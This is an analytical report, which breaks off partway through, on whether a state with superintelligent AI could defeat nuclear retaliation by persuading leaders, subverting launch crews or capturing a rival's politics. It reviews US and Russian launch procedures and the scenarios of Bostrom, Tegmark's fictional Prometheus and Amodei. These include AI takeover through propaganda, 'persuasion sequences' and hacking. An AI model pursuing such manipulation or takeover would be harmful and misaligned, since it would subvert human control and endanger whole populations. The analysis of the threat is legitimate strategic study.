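# Persuasion, subversion and political capture as ways around nuclear retaliation

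## How nuclear retaliation works, and what it would mean to prevent it without destroying weapons

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The largest powers have built their security on it since the 1950s, and it limits what even the strongest of them can do to another. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a state with superintelligent AI could get past that limit without destroying any weapons. It could persuade a rival's leaders not to retaliate, subvert the people and machines that carry their orders, or take over the rival's politics. Nobody has observed such an attempt, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from launch procedures, past crises, experiments on persuasion and the record of foreign interference.

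### Deterrence by the threat of retaliation

*Grand strategy* (McCallion, 2025) describes two ways a state can deter an attack. It can defend itself well enough to convince an adversary that an attack will fail, or threaten a punishment so heavy that even a successful attack would not be worthwhile. Nuclear deterrence relies almost entirely on the threat of punishment, because no country has a reliable defence against a large missile attack. Either way, the adversary has to believe that the state is both able and willing to act.

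The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, explained why threatening punishment works even for the weaker side. Opposing armies cancel each other out, so the stronger one wins, but the capacity to cause pain does not cancel. A country with no hope of stopping an invasion may still be able to destroy the invader's cities, and nothing the invader does in return makes that loss smaller. Schelling also pointed out that killing a hundred million people does nothing to stop the attack that provoked it, especially if the killing comes afterwards. The threat is meant to deter the attack, and once it has failed, carrying it out gains nothing directly. Whether leaders would still carry it out depends on their will, so a would-be persuader would first try to change that.

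The threat of retaliation rests on second-strike capability, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter distinguished this ability from owning many bombs, since a large force may be useless if the enemy hits it first. To strike second, a force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy the target. Failure at any of these six steps prevents retaliation. Making and communicating the decision matters most here, because it depends on people and messages as much as on hardware.

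States have protected their nuclear weapons from attack mainly by hiding them and spreading them out, in hardened silos, on trucks and above all in submarines. A few surviving weapons are enough for retaliation because they can be aimed at cities, which are large and cannot move. Assured Destruction, the doctrine adopted by Robert McNamara, US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, needed a much smaller arsenal than a strategy of hunting Soviet missiles would have, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* recounts. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in a March 2026 interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker who missed just one submarine would therefore probably not achieve any meaningful victory.

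Not everyone accepts that a few nuclear weapons are enough to deter an attack. A commentator in the 1950s assumed that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were dispersed and sheltered, the chance of any one surviving was on the order of one in a million. A long-standing school in US policy, which Winter-Levy calls the damage limitation approach, also sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. This dispute matters a great deal for a first strike, because a strike that destroys 90 percent of an arsenal leaves open whether the remaining weapons are enough. It matters less for the routes this report examines, which aim to stop the order to retaliate from going out. If they succeed, no warheads are used, and if they fail, the whole arsenal is still available.

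Nuclear weapons therefore limit what a stronger state can demand. The US economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet in neither case can the stronger side secure much obedience on matters the weaker side cares about. Winter-Levy says the "balance of nerves" decides such contests, meaning which side cares more and which will run the greater risk of escalation. Demands that concern a state's territory or the survival of its regime reach the limit first.

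Much aggression falls below the threshold for nuclear retaliation. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. They argue that a state that wins the AI race but leaves its rivals' arsenals intact could win proxy wars around the world but still be unable to invade those rivals.

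### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications through which a state makes, authenticates and carries out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Retaliation passes through this system in six stages. The outline below describes the American version, which is the best documented, and follows the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* and a Congressional Research Service summary of launch authority.

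1. Warning. Satellites and radars pick up a launch. Operators look for agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar.
2. Assessment. Commanders combine the sensor data with intelligence and judge whether an attack is really in progress.
3. Decision. The president joins an emergency conference, hears the options and chooses one, which may be to wait.
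4. Authentication. The president proves his identity with codes unique to him, so that the military knows the order is genuine.
5. Transmission. The order travels to submarines, bombers and missile silos.
6. Execution. Crews prepare the weapons and launch them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate that about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space support this sequence. Other nuclear states arrange the stages differently, and the number of people who must consent or cooperate for a launch to happen also varies.

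A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that. Some analysts therefore give the president less than ten minutes to decide, but that limit applies only if he wants to launch before the incoming warheads land. He can also wait, because submarines can stay hidden for months and bombers can take off early. Shanahan (2025), drawing on experience as a US Air Force general, likewise writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that some scenarios compress the decision into minutes, while others leave leaders days or weeks. Waiting gives an attacker more time to influence the leader, but it also means that delaying retaliation for half an hour achieves little. A government can still retaliate a week later if it keeps control of its surviving forces, which the nuclear policy specialist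 John R. Harvey counts among the basic functions of the nuclear command and control system.

Command and control also has two conflicting duties. Positive control ensures that weapons are used when properly ordered, and negative control ensures that they are never used otherwise. Codes and cross-checks serve negative control, but each adds a point at which a valid order could stall. A state that guards heavily against an unauthorised launch may therefore give a subverter more opportunities to block a valid order.

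### The three usual routes

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, lists the three methods usually discussed for escaping retaliation. An attacker could destroy all of its rival's weapons before the rival launches any, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the communications that carry warnings and orders. Or it could build missile defences strong enough to stop whatever the rival still fires.

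All three would have to work almost perfectly. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could bring such an attack within reach by making satellites, interceptors and underwater drones cheap. Even so, the attacker would have to counter submarines, mobile launchers, silos and the rival's early warning systems all at once. It also could not rehearse against the real targets, because the rival might mistake a rehearsal for the start of the war.

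A formula in the Department of Defense handbook helps to show what these methods leave out. Planners calculate the probability that a weapon arrives at its target as

probability of arrival = reliability × survival before launch × penetration of defences.

A first strike affects the second term and missile defence the third. The formula has no term for whether anyone gives the order. That is reasonable for a planner whose job begins with the order, but it hides a weakness that more warheads cannot fix. Suppose 100 warheads survive an attack and each has only a 5 percent chance of getting through, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 percent. Now let *q* be the probability that a valid order goes out and the crews obey it. The chance of any retaliation becomes *q* × 99.4 percent. Another thousand warheads could raise that no higher than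 *q*, so retaliation remains unlikely if *q* is small. A second, independent way for a launch to happen, such as sealed instructions aboard a submarine, does help.

### Persuasion, subversion and political capture

In proposals to attack *q*, the attacker is a superintelligent state. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses human beings in every cognitive field, and a superintelligent state has such AI at its service while its rivals have nothing comparable. As of December 2026, no state is known to be in that position. The strongest public models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and the leading laboratories hold stronger models that they have not released. Progress is uneven, though, and in June 2026 Pimpale still described AI's abilities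 in engineering outside software as nascent. The term "superintelligent state" also assumes that the state controls its AI, which present methods for aligning and monitoring models do not guarantee.

Persuasion acts on assessment and decision. The attacker tries to change what the rival's leaders and advisers believe (there is no attack, or some other country launched it) or what they want (retaliation would serve nobody now). The strong form requires superpersuasion, a hypothetical ability of AI to change people's beliefs or decisions far more effectively than any human can. A weaker form needs only a channel that the leader trusts. Shanahan expects adversaries to use AI to corrupt the judgement of senior leaders, for example with forged recordings. He worries that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, would make errors harder to catch under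 stress. A persuader who starts when the warning arrives has minutes, one who starts during a slow crisis may have weeks, and one who starts in peacetime could spend years winning a leader's confidence. Threats don't count as persuasion here, because a leader who holds back for fear of a second, larger attack has yielded to ordinary coercion, which any nuclear power can already attempt.

Subversion means turning members or systems of a rival's command chain so that they fail to act, or act for someone else. It mostly targets authentication, transmission and execution, though silencing a warning system would also work. Subversion is similar to cutting the rival's communications, but a dead network alerts its owners. Some states have prepared for losing communications through pre-delegation, which gives subordinates advance authority to launch under stated conditions, such as the death of the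 leadership. A subverted network seems healthy until someone needs it. The effect takes minutes, but the preparation would probably take months or years, and the subverter has to escape notice throughout. Discovery could be very dangerous. US defence officials regard an attack on these systems during a conflict as highly escalatory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

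Political capture means gaining control of a rival's government or institutions, so that those who hold its weapons no longer want to use them against the captor. All six stages can keep working. It is the slowest of the three methods, taking years or decades. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* offers the Soviet Union as a precedent of sorts, because the economic pressure of the arms race contributed to its political collapse even though the United States never defeated it militarily. The example is better evidence that a nuclear state can collapse without firing its weapons than that an outsider can take it over, since Russia inherited the Soviet arsenal and still points it at the United States.

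Persuasion, subversion and political capture can overlap. Ten years of successfully persuading a ruling party would be hard to tell apart from capturing it, and subversion may involve persuading an officer to change sides.

### Stopping retaliation, or removing the occasion for it

An attacker might try to strike or invade and then prevent retaliation, or it might try to get what it wants without ever giving its rival an occasion to retaliate. Political capture serves the second aim. Persuasion and subversion could serve either, and how plausible they look depends heavily on which aim a writer has in mind.

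Preventing retaliation after an attack is the harder of the two. The rival's command system is then at its most alert, its leaders have just seen their people die, and the method has to block every path to a launch for as long as weapons survive. The attacker also has to know beforehand that it will work. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system could locate all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty would believe it, and believe it enough to launch. A promise that the AI had won over the rival's leader, or enough of his officers, would be even harder to check. The attacker could test persuasion on small matters, but a leader's concession on a tariff would be very weak evidence of what he would do after losing a city.

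An attacker who tries to remove the occasion for retaliation can proceed by trial and error. If a leader resists or a recruit turns out to be loyal, the failure sets the attacker back but need not start a war. The attacker can also use salami tactics, taking what it wants in steps that are each too small to justify a war. But nobody can reliably say where the nuclear threshold lies. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concedes that a leader might endure a great deal of harm without escalating, or react violently to a minor provocation that happens to touch a sensitive issue.

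## What writers on superintelligence have claimed

Few writers on superintelligence have worked out in detail how an attacker would persuade, subvert or capture a nuclear rival. The idea usually gets a sentence or a paragraph in a longer text about something else. Writers also differ over whether the attacker would have to influence a whole population, a ruling elite, a single leader, or the people who operate the weapons.

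### Bostrom on persuading nations to disarm

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Social manipulation covers psychological modelling, rhetoric and persuasion, and one use he gave for it is persuading states to adopt a course of action. An AI that initially lacked these social abilities could still build them if it were good enough at AI research.

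*Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, explains that an AI has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could out-argue any one person would not qualify. This definition suits the nuclear case, where a persuader faces a leader supported by advisers, officers and standing procedures. But anyone who assumes that an AI has a superpower in persuasion has already assumed that organised resistance will fail, which is the point in dispute.

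Bostrom's remark about disarmament comes from an earlier discussion of whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, would use it to become the only power in the world. The United States may have had such a lead in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons, but conquering the world with them would have taken an almost unthinkable toll. A bigger technological lead would reduce that toll. Bostrom imagines a country that could safely disarm every other at the press of a button. He then imagines one with an even greater lead, which runs an extremely effective propaganda campaign for global unity and persuades most people in other nations, so that those nations disarm voluntarily.

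The passage is more about motive than feasibility. Bostrom wants to show that a strong enough power would be tempted, and he describes even the push-button version as almost magical. He places persuasion after forcible disarmament on his scale, so he seems to think it would take a larger lead. The persuasion he describes is also aimed at the general public, and winning over most of the population might not change who holds the weapons in a country where one leader can order a launch and never faces a real election.

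Elsewhere in the book, the attacker is an AI acting for itself. Bostrom writes that it might gain power by hijacking political processes, biasing the flow of information or hacking into weapon systems, though he suspects these methods would be needlessly slow for an AI that could build its own advanced technology. He also warns against fixating on the details of any such scenario, because nobody can know them.

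In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the assumption behind these claims, that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant's much larger brain has not given it control over mice. Applied to persuasion, the objection is that even a brilliant argument works only if the listener is willing to be persuaded.

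In his account of the Cold War, Bostrom describes how Ronald Reagan offered at the 1986 Reykjavík summit to share American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union, so that both countries would be safer. Mikhail Gorbachev thought the offer was a ruse, since the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. The proposal appeared to serve both sides but failed because of who made it. A superintelligent state that argued its case openly would have the same problem, so it would have good reason to hide its identity.

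### Tegmark's story of a hidden takeover

Hidden sponsorship is central to the plot of *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), a story that Nautilus magazine excerpted from MIT professor Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. The Omegas, a secret team inside a technology company, build an AI called Prometheus that quickly becomes superintelligent. Tegmark presents the story as fiction and ends by asking whether anything remotely like it could happen.

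The Omegas first get rich from online piecework and animated films. Within a year they also run free news channels around the world, which carry no advertising and deliberately lose money because the first aim is to win trust. In divided countries they give each political faction its own channel under separate ownership, and they buy influential existing channels through proxies. Where a government censors the news, they comply at first, and Prometheus advises them on whom to bribe.

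About two years after the launch, the Omegas begin to use the trust they have won. Their channels soften their coverage of old enemies. Films and documentaries dramatise nuclear war, and scientists and politicians who favour de-escalation get plenty of airtime. Political support grows for taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and shrinking the arsenals. Online courses include what Tegmark calls "persuasion sequences", series of videos that each shift the viewer's opinion a little and make the next video more attractive. Parties that favour military spending cuts, free trade and open borders then win landslide elections with candidates Prometheus has picked. An international alliance controlled by the Omegas gradually takes over the work of national governments. A few dictators and others who refuse to be bought resist violently, but all of them fall in orchestrated coups or mass uprisings.

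The story describes political capture in more detail than any other text. No government in it ever sees an attack that it could answer with nuclear weapons. The story also shows how much political capture might rely on material benefits rather than persuasion. The Omegas create jobs, cut the cost of renewable energy and pay for schools. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of humanity earned about 4 percent of global income, so the Omegas can win its votes by sharing a modest part of their profits. In the podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman described an AI takeover that likewise included offers of technology and other advantages to collaborating countries. A state made rich by AI could probably buy a lot of goodwill without superhuman skill at persuasion.

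Tegmark's story gives little detail on the hardest parts of the nuclear problem. He covers the dictators in one sentence and does not say whether any of them has nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed ruler who suspects that foreigners are behind an uprising is much more dangerous than a party that loses an election. Tegmark also does not explain how the last weapons are eliminated as arsenals shrink, and a country can scrap most of its warheads and still keep enough to deter an invader. The Omegas are a private team that nobody is watching, whereas a state with superintelligence would be the first suspect whenever something strange happened in a rival's politics.

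### "Escalation management" in three kinds of rival

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* starts with the military problem of overcoming nuclear retaliation. The essayist, writing after the Trump administration announced its Golden Dome missile shield in 2025, doubts that better hardware alone would be enough. A large technological lead might make a disarming first strike possible, but its success would not be certain enough to justify the risk. Missile defence is very expensive, since the United States would need more than 1,600 space-based interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile.

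The essayist therefore adds a third route, "escalation management", in which the attacker convinces the rival not to launch through salami tactics, persuasion or both. The main example is Taiwan. The United States would gradually build up overwhelming conventional forces, while sophisticated propaganda spread the view among the Chinese elite that a war over the island would be unwinnable and humiliating. Deniable automated attacks would meanwhile hold back the rival's industry and military research.

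This example mixes persuasion with ordinary coercion. If the United States really had such forces, the Chinese elite would be right to think the war unwinnable, and the propaganda would only speed up a conclusion they could reach by themselves. Superpersuasion would matter more if it could make leaders believe something false, or give up something they could defend.

Because the nuclear threshold is so hard to predict, the attacker's AI would have to either simulate the leaders' decisions accurately or manipulate the leaders. The essayist argues that an AI with generally superhuman abilities must also be superhumanly persuasive, but is unsure whether that would be enough to sway leaders on their most vital decisions. The essayist tentatively concludes that superpersuasion would work very well on an unaided person and much less well on a leader with AI advisers. The section on persuasion experiments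 covers this question.

The conclusions differ by country. The United States would probably fail to overcome China's nuclear deterrent, even if it built human-level AI first. China has its own AI industry, which could protect its leaders from persuasion, automate its factories and help it develop new weapons. As long as the United States remained unsure that a first strike would work, China would have time to protect its arsenal better, which would give it still more time.

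Russia has a much larger and more varied arsenal, but the essayist considers it more exposed because it has almost no ability to compete in AI. Unless a country such as China supplied it with models and computing power, its economy and conventional forces would become obsolete. The United States might then only have to outgrow Russia and wait for the Russian political system to collapse.

The smaller nuclear powers look easiest to overcome. They have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them, and they depend more on other countries, as North Korea does on Chinese coal and food. However, North Korea built its arsenal while it depended on China, which weakens the example.

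The essayist considers persuasion directly only in the case of China, and expects it to fail there. In these verdicts, Russia and the smaller powers lose mainly because of economic decline, and the smaller ones also because they are more vulnerable to a first strike. The essay therefore supports the claim that a nuclear state without AI could become weak and dependent much better than the claim that someone could talk its leaders out of retaliating.

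### Amodei on operators, propaganda and the missing moment

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, considers what would happen if a single country controlled what he calls powerful AI. He defines this as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks that country would outsmart the others at every turn. He then takes up the objection that the others could always threaten nuclear retaliation.

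Amodei writes that he is "not totally sure" nuclear deterrence would hold, because powerful AI might find and strike submarines, conduct influence operations against the operators of nuclear weapons infrastructure, or attack the satellites that detect launches. The influence operations would be a form of subversion, but he does not specify which operators he means, how many the attacker would need to influence, or what they would do once influenced. Disabling the satellites would not stop submarines from retaliating later.

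He also worries about political capture, in which a country falls to AI surveillance and AI propaganda alone, without any clear moment when its leaders could see what was happening and decide that a nuclear response was appropriate. (A later section covers whether a gradual takeover could stay below that threshold.) He points to "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends" as signs that present models already have a powerful psychological influence on some people. He thinks a much stronger model that got to know people over months or years could brainwash many of them, and perhaps most, into any ideology.

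Amodei describes these tools mainly as ways for a ruler to control his own population, though, and using them to conquer a foreign country would be much harder. A government can install surveillance at home and arrest the people it catches, but a foreign attacker would first have to get the rival's citizens to use its AI in their daily lives, and a rival that feared this could ban the products. Surveillance would still help an attacker who broke into the rival's networks, because it would show which officials were discontented or open to blackmail.

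In a footnote to the passage, Amodei recommends that nuclear-armed democracies make their deterrents more secure, but warns them not to assume that this will solve the problem, since nobody knows what powerful AI will be able to do or which defences will work against it. In a second footnote, he considers a deterrent that still works. An attacker might call the defender's bluff, because it is unclear whether a democracy would use nuclear weapons against a swarm of drones, even one that might conquer it. Disagreement between the two sides about how well the deterrent worked could also destabilise a crisis. Calling a bluff exploits a doubt about the will to retaliate that has existed since the start of the nuclear age, and it requires no superpersuasion.

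At the beginning of the essay, Amodei writes that nothing in it is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". He grants that the methods he lists may not be feasible, and concludes that the stakes are too high to rely on that. This is a good reason to take precautions, but it does not show how probable the danger is. He is also defending a policy in this part of the essay, where he argues for keeping advanced chips from China, supplying AI to democratic armed forces, and using AI to help democracies' intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". China and Russia both have nuclear weapons, and he does not discuss in this part how such a state might react if it discovered the attempt.

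### Writers who concentrate on hardware

Much of the other strategic writing on AI and deterrence deals mainly with physical attack and defence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry chiefly that AI could produce a new weapon that upends nuclear deterrence and gives one state a monopoly on power. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also focused on the three usual routes in their 80,000 Hours interview. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers only technical feasibility and sets politics aside.

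Only some of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's reasons for doubting that AI will end deterrence apply to persuasion and subversion. They stress that even 5 percent of an arsenal is enough to deter an attack, but surviving weapons do not help if no launch order goes out. In the 80,000 Hours interview, they also say that an attacker cannot safely test a cyberattack on a nuclear network, and that some states can retaliate even with their command networks disabled. Both of these points apply directly to subversion.

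Pimpale lists everything a first strike would have to achieve at once. A similar list could be useful for examining persuasion, subversion and capture, but none of the writers who favour those routes has drawn one up.

### What each route requires

Persuasion, subversion and political capture all require the attacker to do the same five things. It must gain access to the right people or systems, change what they do, leave out no one who could retaliate, act at the right time, and conceal what it is doing until the rival can no longer respond.

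Persuasion works only if:

1. Access. The attacker can get its messages to the leader who decides on retaliation, or to people that leader trusts. Launch procedures show who takes part in the decision, and the record of foreign interference shows how close outsiders have come to such people.
2. Effect. The messages change the leader's decision even when the survival of the country seems to depend on it. Experiments on AI persuasion give the most direct evidence, although no experiment can reproduce those stakes. Deterrence theory and decision experiments help to show how firm the will to retaliate is to begin with.
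3. Coverage. Everyone else who could order or carry out retaliation also holds back, from agreement or from obedience. This depends on launch procedures, and on how subordinates have behaved in past crises when they disagreed with their leaders.
4. Timing. The leader changes his mind before ordering a launch and does not change it back while any weapons survive. Past crises show how much time leaders have had, and persuasion experiments that question people again weeks later show whether the effects last.
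5. Concealment. The leader does not recognise the messages as an enemy's work, or finds them convincing anyway. War games and experiments with AI advisers can test whether people notice bad advice under pressure.

Subversion works only if:

6. Access. The attacker can reach the officers, technicians or machines that carry an order to the weapons. Past betrayals show how spies have recruited people in secret posts. Public evidence about the machines is thinner, because states keep the details secret.
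7. Effect. The recruits fail to act when a genuine order arrives, and the corrupted machines fail in ways that nobody can repair in time. Past crises include officers who hesitated, but an officer who doubts a warning on a screen is in a very different position from one whose country has just lost its cities.
8. Coverage. The attacker blocks every path to a launch, including submarine crews with sealed instructions and subordinates with pre-delegated authority. Launch procedures are the main evidence.
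9. Timing. The failures happen together when the attacker needs them and last as long as the surviving weapons do. Until then the recruits have to stay loyal to the attacker and stay in the right posts. Staffing rules and the careers of known spies bear on this.
10. Concealment. No test, investigation or confession exposes the plot beforehand. The history of espionage is a biased guide here, because historians know far more about the spies who were caught than about any who never were.

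Political capture works only if:

11. Access. The attacker can operate inside the rival's media, parties, businesses or ruling elite. The record of foreign interference tests this, and it should differ a good deal between democracies and autocracies.
12. Effect. The attacker's influence amounts to control of the government, which takes far more than shifting an election by a few points. The same record shows what past campaigns have achieved.
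13. Coverage. Control extends to the armed forces and security services, and no faction that rejects the new government keeps weapons it can use. The cases in which states gave up nuclear weapons show who had to agree and what persuaded them.
14. Timing. The attacker finishes before the rival develops comparable AI, and before its leaders decide to use their weapons while they still can. Forecasts of AI progress bear on the first condition, and the behaviour of nuclear states under growing pressure bears on the second.
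15. Concealment. The rival either fails to notice the takeover or never meets a single step that seems to justify nuclear war. Past uses of salami tactics against nuclear powers offer the closest comparison.

A route fails if any one of its five premises is false, so moderate confidence in each premise does not justify much confidence in the route. If each premise independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The true figure would be higher if the premises were linked, which is likely, because an AI that was extremely good at changing minds would probably also be good at finding the right people and hiding what it had done.

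The attacker also has to decide how much risk it can accept. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues, in a reply to a reader, that a state that values its own civilians would need to be almost certain of winning with almost no losses, while an authoritarian state or a misaligned AI might act with a much smaller lead. Even if each premise is 98 percent likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is only about 90 percent. A government that planned to strike first and rely on persuasion or subversion to prevent retaliation would be accepting roughly a one in ten chance of losing its cities, unless it discovered the faulty premise before it attacked.

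## What launch procedures show about how many people would have to be turned

Launching a nuclear weapon requires several people, and an attacker who wants to prevent retaliation can try to turn some of them, which means persuading, bribing, blackmailing or deceiving them into withholding cooperation. Negative control makes this easier, because if two officers must turn their keys together, either can prevent the launch by doing nothing.

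Other arrangements favour retaliation. Pre-delegation and standing orders let subordinates act when their leader cannot, and a state with many separate chains of command can retaliate through any chain that still works. The attacker therefore has to break every chain, although one refusal is enough to break a chain. The number of people the attacker must turn depends mostly on whether the chains pass through the same person.

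In *The Finger on the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) compared the launch procedures of all nine nuclear states and noted that little had been published on the subject since a 1975 report to the US House of Representatives. They distinguish the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry one out. A president can order a launch but relies on others to fire the weapons, such as missile crews, who have no authority to launch on their own.

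### The United States

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. This sole authority goes back to a policy the National Security Council adopted in 1948, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024 (Knight-Boyle, *All the King's Weapons*, 2025). Most debate about it concerns a president who launches without good reason. Someone trying to prevent retaliation would be interested in a president who does not launch after an attack, because nobody else may give the order while the president is alive and able to serve.

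Advisers can argue with the president, but they have no vote. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Mark Milley told Congress when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. Blair (2018) reports in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, were on the call. An attacker who turned half the cabinet would therefore gain little unless the president was listening to those members.

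The procedure also pushes the president towards launching, which Blair calls "jamming". The briefing on options may last 30 seconds, the president may have six minutes or less to decide, and everyone involved expects him to authorise a response at once. A persuader would have to overcome that pressure to get the president to hold back when the warning came. The time pressure would ease once the warheads had landed, but by then the president would know that the attack was real.

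To give the order, the president reads a code from a card, nicknamed the "biscuit", to an officer at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The code only proves who he is, and the codes that unlock the weapons are at the command centre and its alternates. The vice president also has a card. Knight-Boyle repeats a report that Bill Clinton lost his card for months, and says the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after the 1981 attempt on his life.

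The command centre then takes a minute or two to turn the decision into a message of about 150 characters and send it to the submarines, bombers and missile silos. Blair points out that senior commanders receive the message at the same time as the crews, and that an order to cancel would almost certainly arrive too late. Turning those commanders would therefore do little to stop a launch once the message had gone out. The command centre is a more important point of failure because every order normally passes through it, but Strategic Command's own centre in Nebraska can replace it, and airborne command posts can take over if both are out of action.

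Even in this well-documented system, the public record does not settle whether a second senior official has to take part. A Pentagon official testified in 2017 that the chain of command runs from the president through the secretary of defense. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, says the order can go straight to the commanders and that the secretary has no authority to stop it, and Blair agrees. If they are wrong, the secretary is another person whose refusal could stop every launch.

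The two-person rule applies at the end of the chain, where crews compare the code in the message with one on a sealed card in their safe. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer must each enter a combination to open the safe, and a launch reportedly takes four officers in all. Any of the four could keep that boat from firing, but this would not affect the other boats.

Missile silos are harder to block in this way. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch them. Knight-Boyle notes that six officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. To stop four of the five crews, an attacker would have to turn at least one officer in each, all on duty at the right time. That would block 50 missiles out of about 400, and an airborne command post might still be able to launch them.

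If the president dies, his powers pass to the vice president and then down a long list of officials. Since 1980, one of them has stayed away whenever the rest gather in one place. During the Cold War, presidents also relied on pre-delegation. According to Lewis and Tertrais, senior commanders had authority from 1957 to 1968 to use nuclear weapons if there was no time for a presidential decision or no way to reach the president. The joint US and Canadian air defence command had authority until 1992, but only to use low-yield defensive weapons. By Blair's account, extensive pre-delegation continued through the Reagan presidency and was rolled back at the end of the Cold War. A president could legally bring it back.

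These arrangements cover a president who is dead, incapacitated or out of contact, but not one who is healthy and reachable and decides against retaliation.

### Russia

Russian doctrine gives the decision to the president, but published accounts disagree about who else must take part. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff (the body that directs the armed forces) each have a portable terminal called a Cheget, the Russian "nuclear briefcase". In his account, permission to launch takes effect when codes arrive from at least two of the three terminals. Valery Yarynich, whose book is a standard reference on the subject, wrote that the three leaders prepare the authorisation together, so each may be able to block it. According to an older page, the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic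 Command and Control*, the General Staff holds the codes and can launch with or without political permission.

The disagreement makes a large difference to an attacker. Suppose the attacker has a 5 percent chance of turning each of the three leaders, independently of the others. If all three must agree to a launch, the chance of blocking it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. If any two can order a launch, the attacker must turn at least two of them to block it, and the chance falls to about 0.7 percent. If the General Staff can act alone, turning the president might achieve nothing.

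*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter based on the few unclassified reports available, describes how a launch order would travel. Early-warning satellites and radars produce a "missile attack" signal, which activates a communications network linking the three leaders. The president issues a preliminary command that connects the parts of the system so that it can carry a launch order. If he then decides to strike, the General Staff's central command post sends out the order with the necessary codes over many backup channels. In a first strike there would be no warning signal, so the president and the defence minister would have to order staff to generate one by hand, a rule that keeps the president from starting a nuclear war alone.

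Soviet planners feared that an attack on Moscow would kill everyone entitled to give the order. The system therefore allows the central command post, or one of several reserve posts, to launch without the president if three conditions hold:

1. The equipment confirms that communications with the president have failed.
2. Sensors detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
3. The president has already authorised this kind of retaliation, probably at an early stage of the crisis.

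The Perimeter system is one way to send the order in these circumstances. Its command rockets fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes and broadcast the launch order and codes. Missiles in silos can respond to the broadcast without any action by their crews, and submarines and bombers can probably receive it too.

A person in a command post has to order the launch of Perimeter's rockets, although Western writers often call the system the "Dead Hand" and describe it as fully automatic. The original plan included an automatic mode, in which the rockets would fly unless someone stopped a countdown. According to the chapter, the designers rejected this mode because there might be nobody able to stop the countdown after a false alarm, and the system apparently never entered service in that form. The evidence is thin, however. The commander of Russia's rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that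 Perimeter existed and was on duty, but Ryabikhin describes its capabilities as unknown.

Perimeter would make recruiting missile crews much less useful. The rocket forces have almost 6,000 officers on duty, so turning enough of them would already be very hard, and Perimeter's command rockets can bypass many of them. Russia also planned a new generation of equipment to send orders directly to the launchers. Removing people from the chain leaves fewer who can refuse an order, but it also makes more of the arsenal depend on the same machines.

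The back-up protects much less against persuasion. The first condition is not met while the president is alive and in contact with his command posts, and a president who wanted to prevent retaliation could withhold the advance authorisation that the third requires. The defence minister and the generals might still disobey or remove him.

### Britain and France

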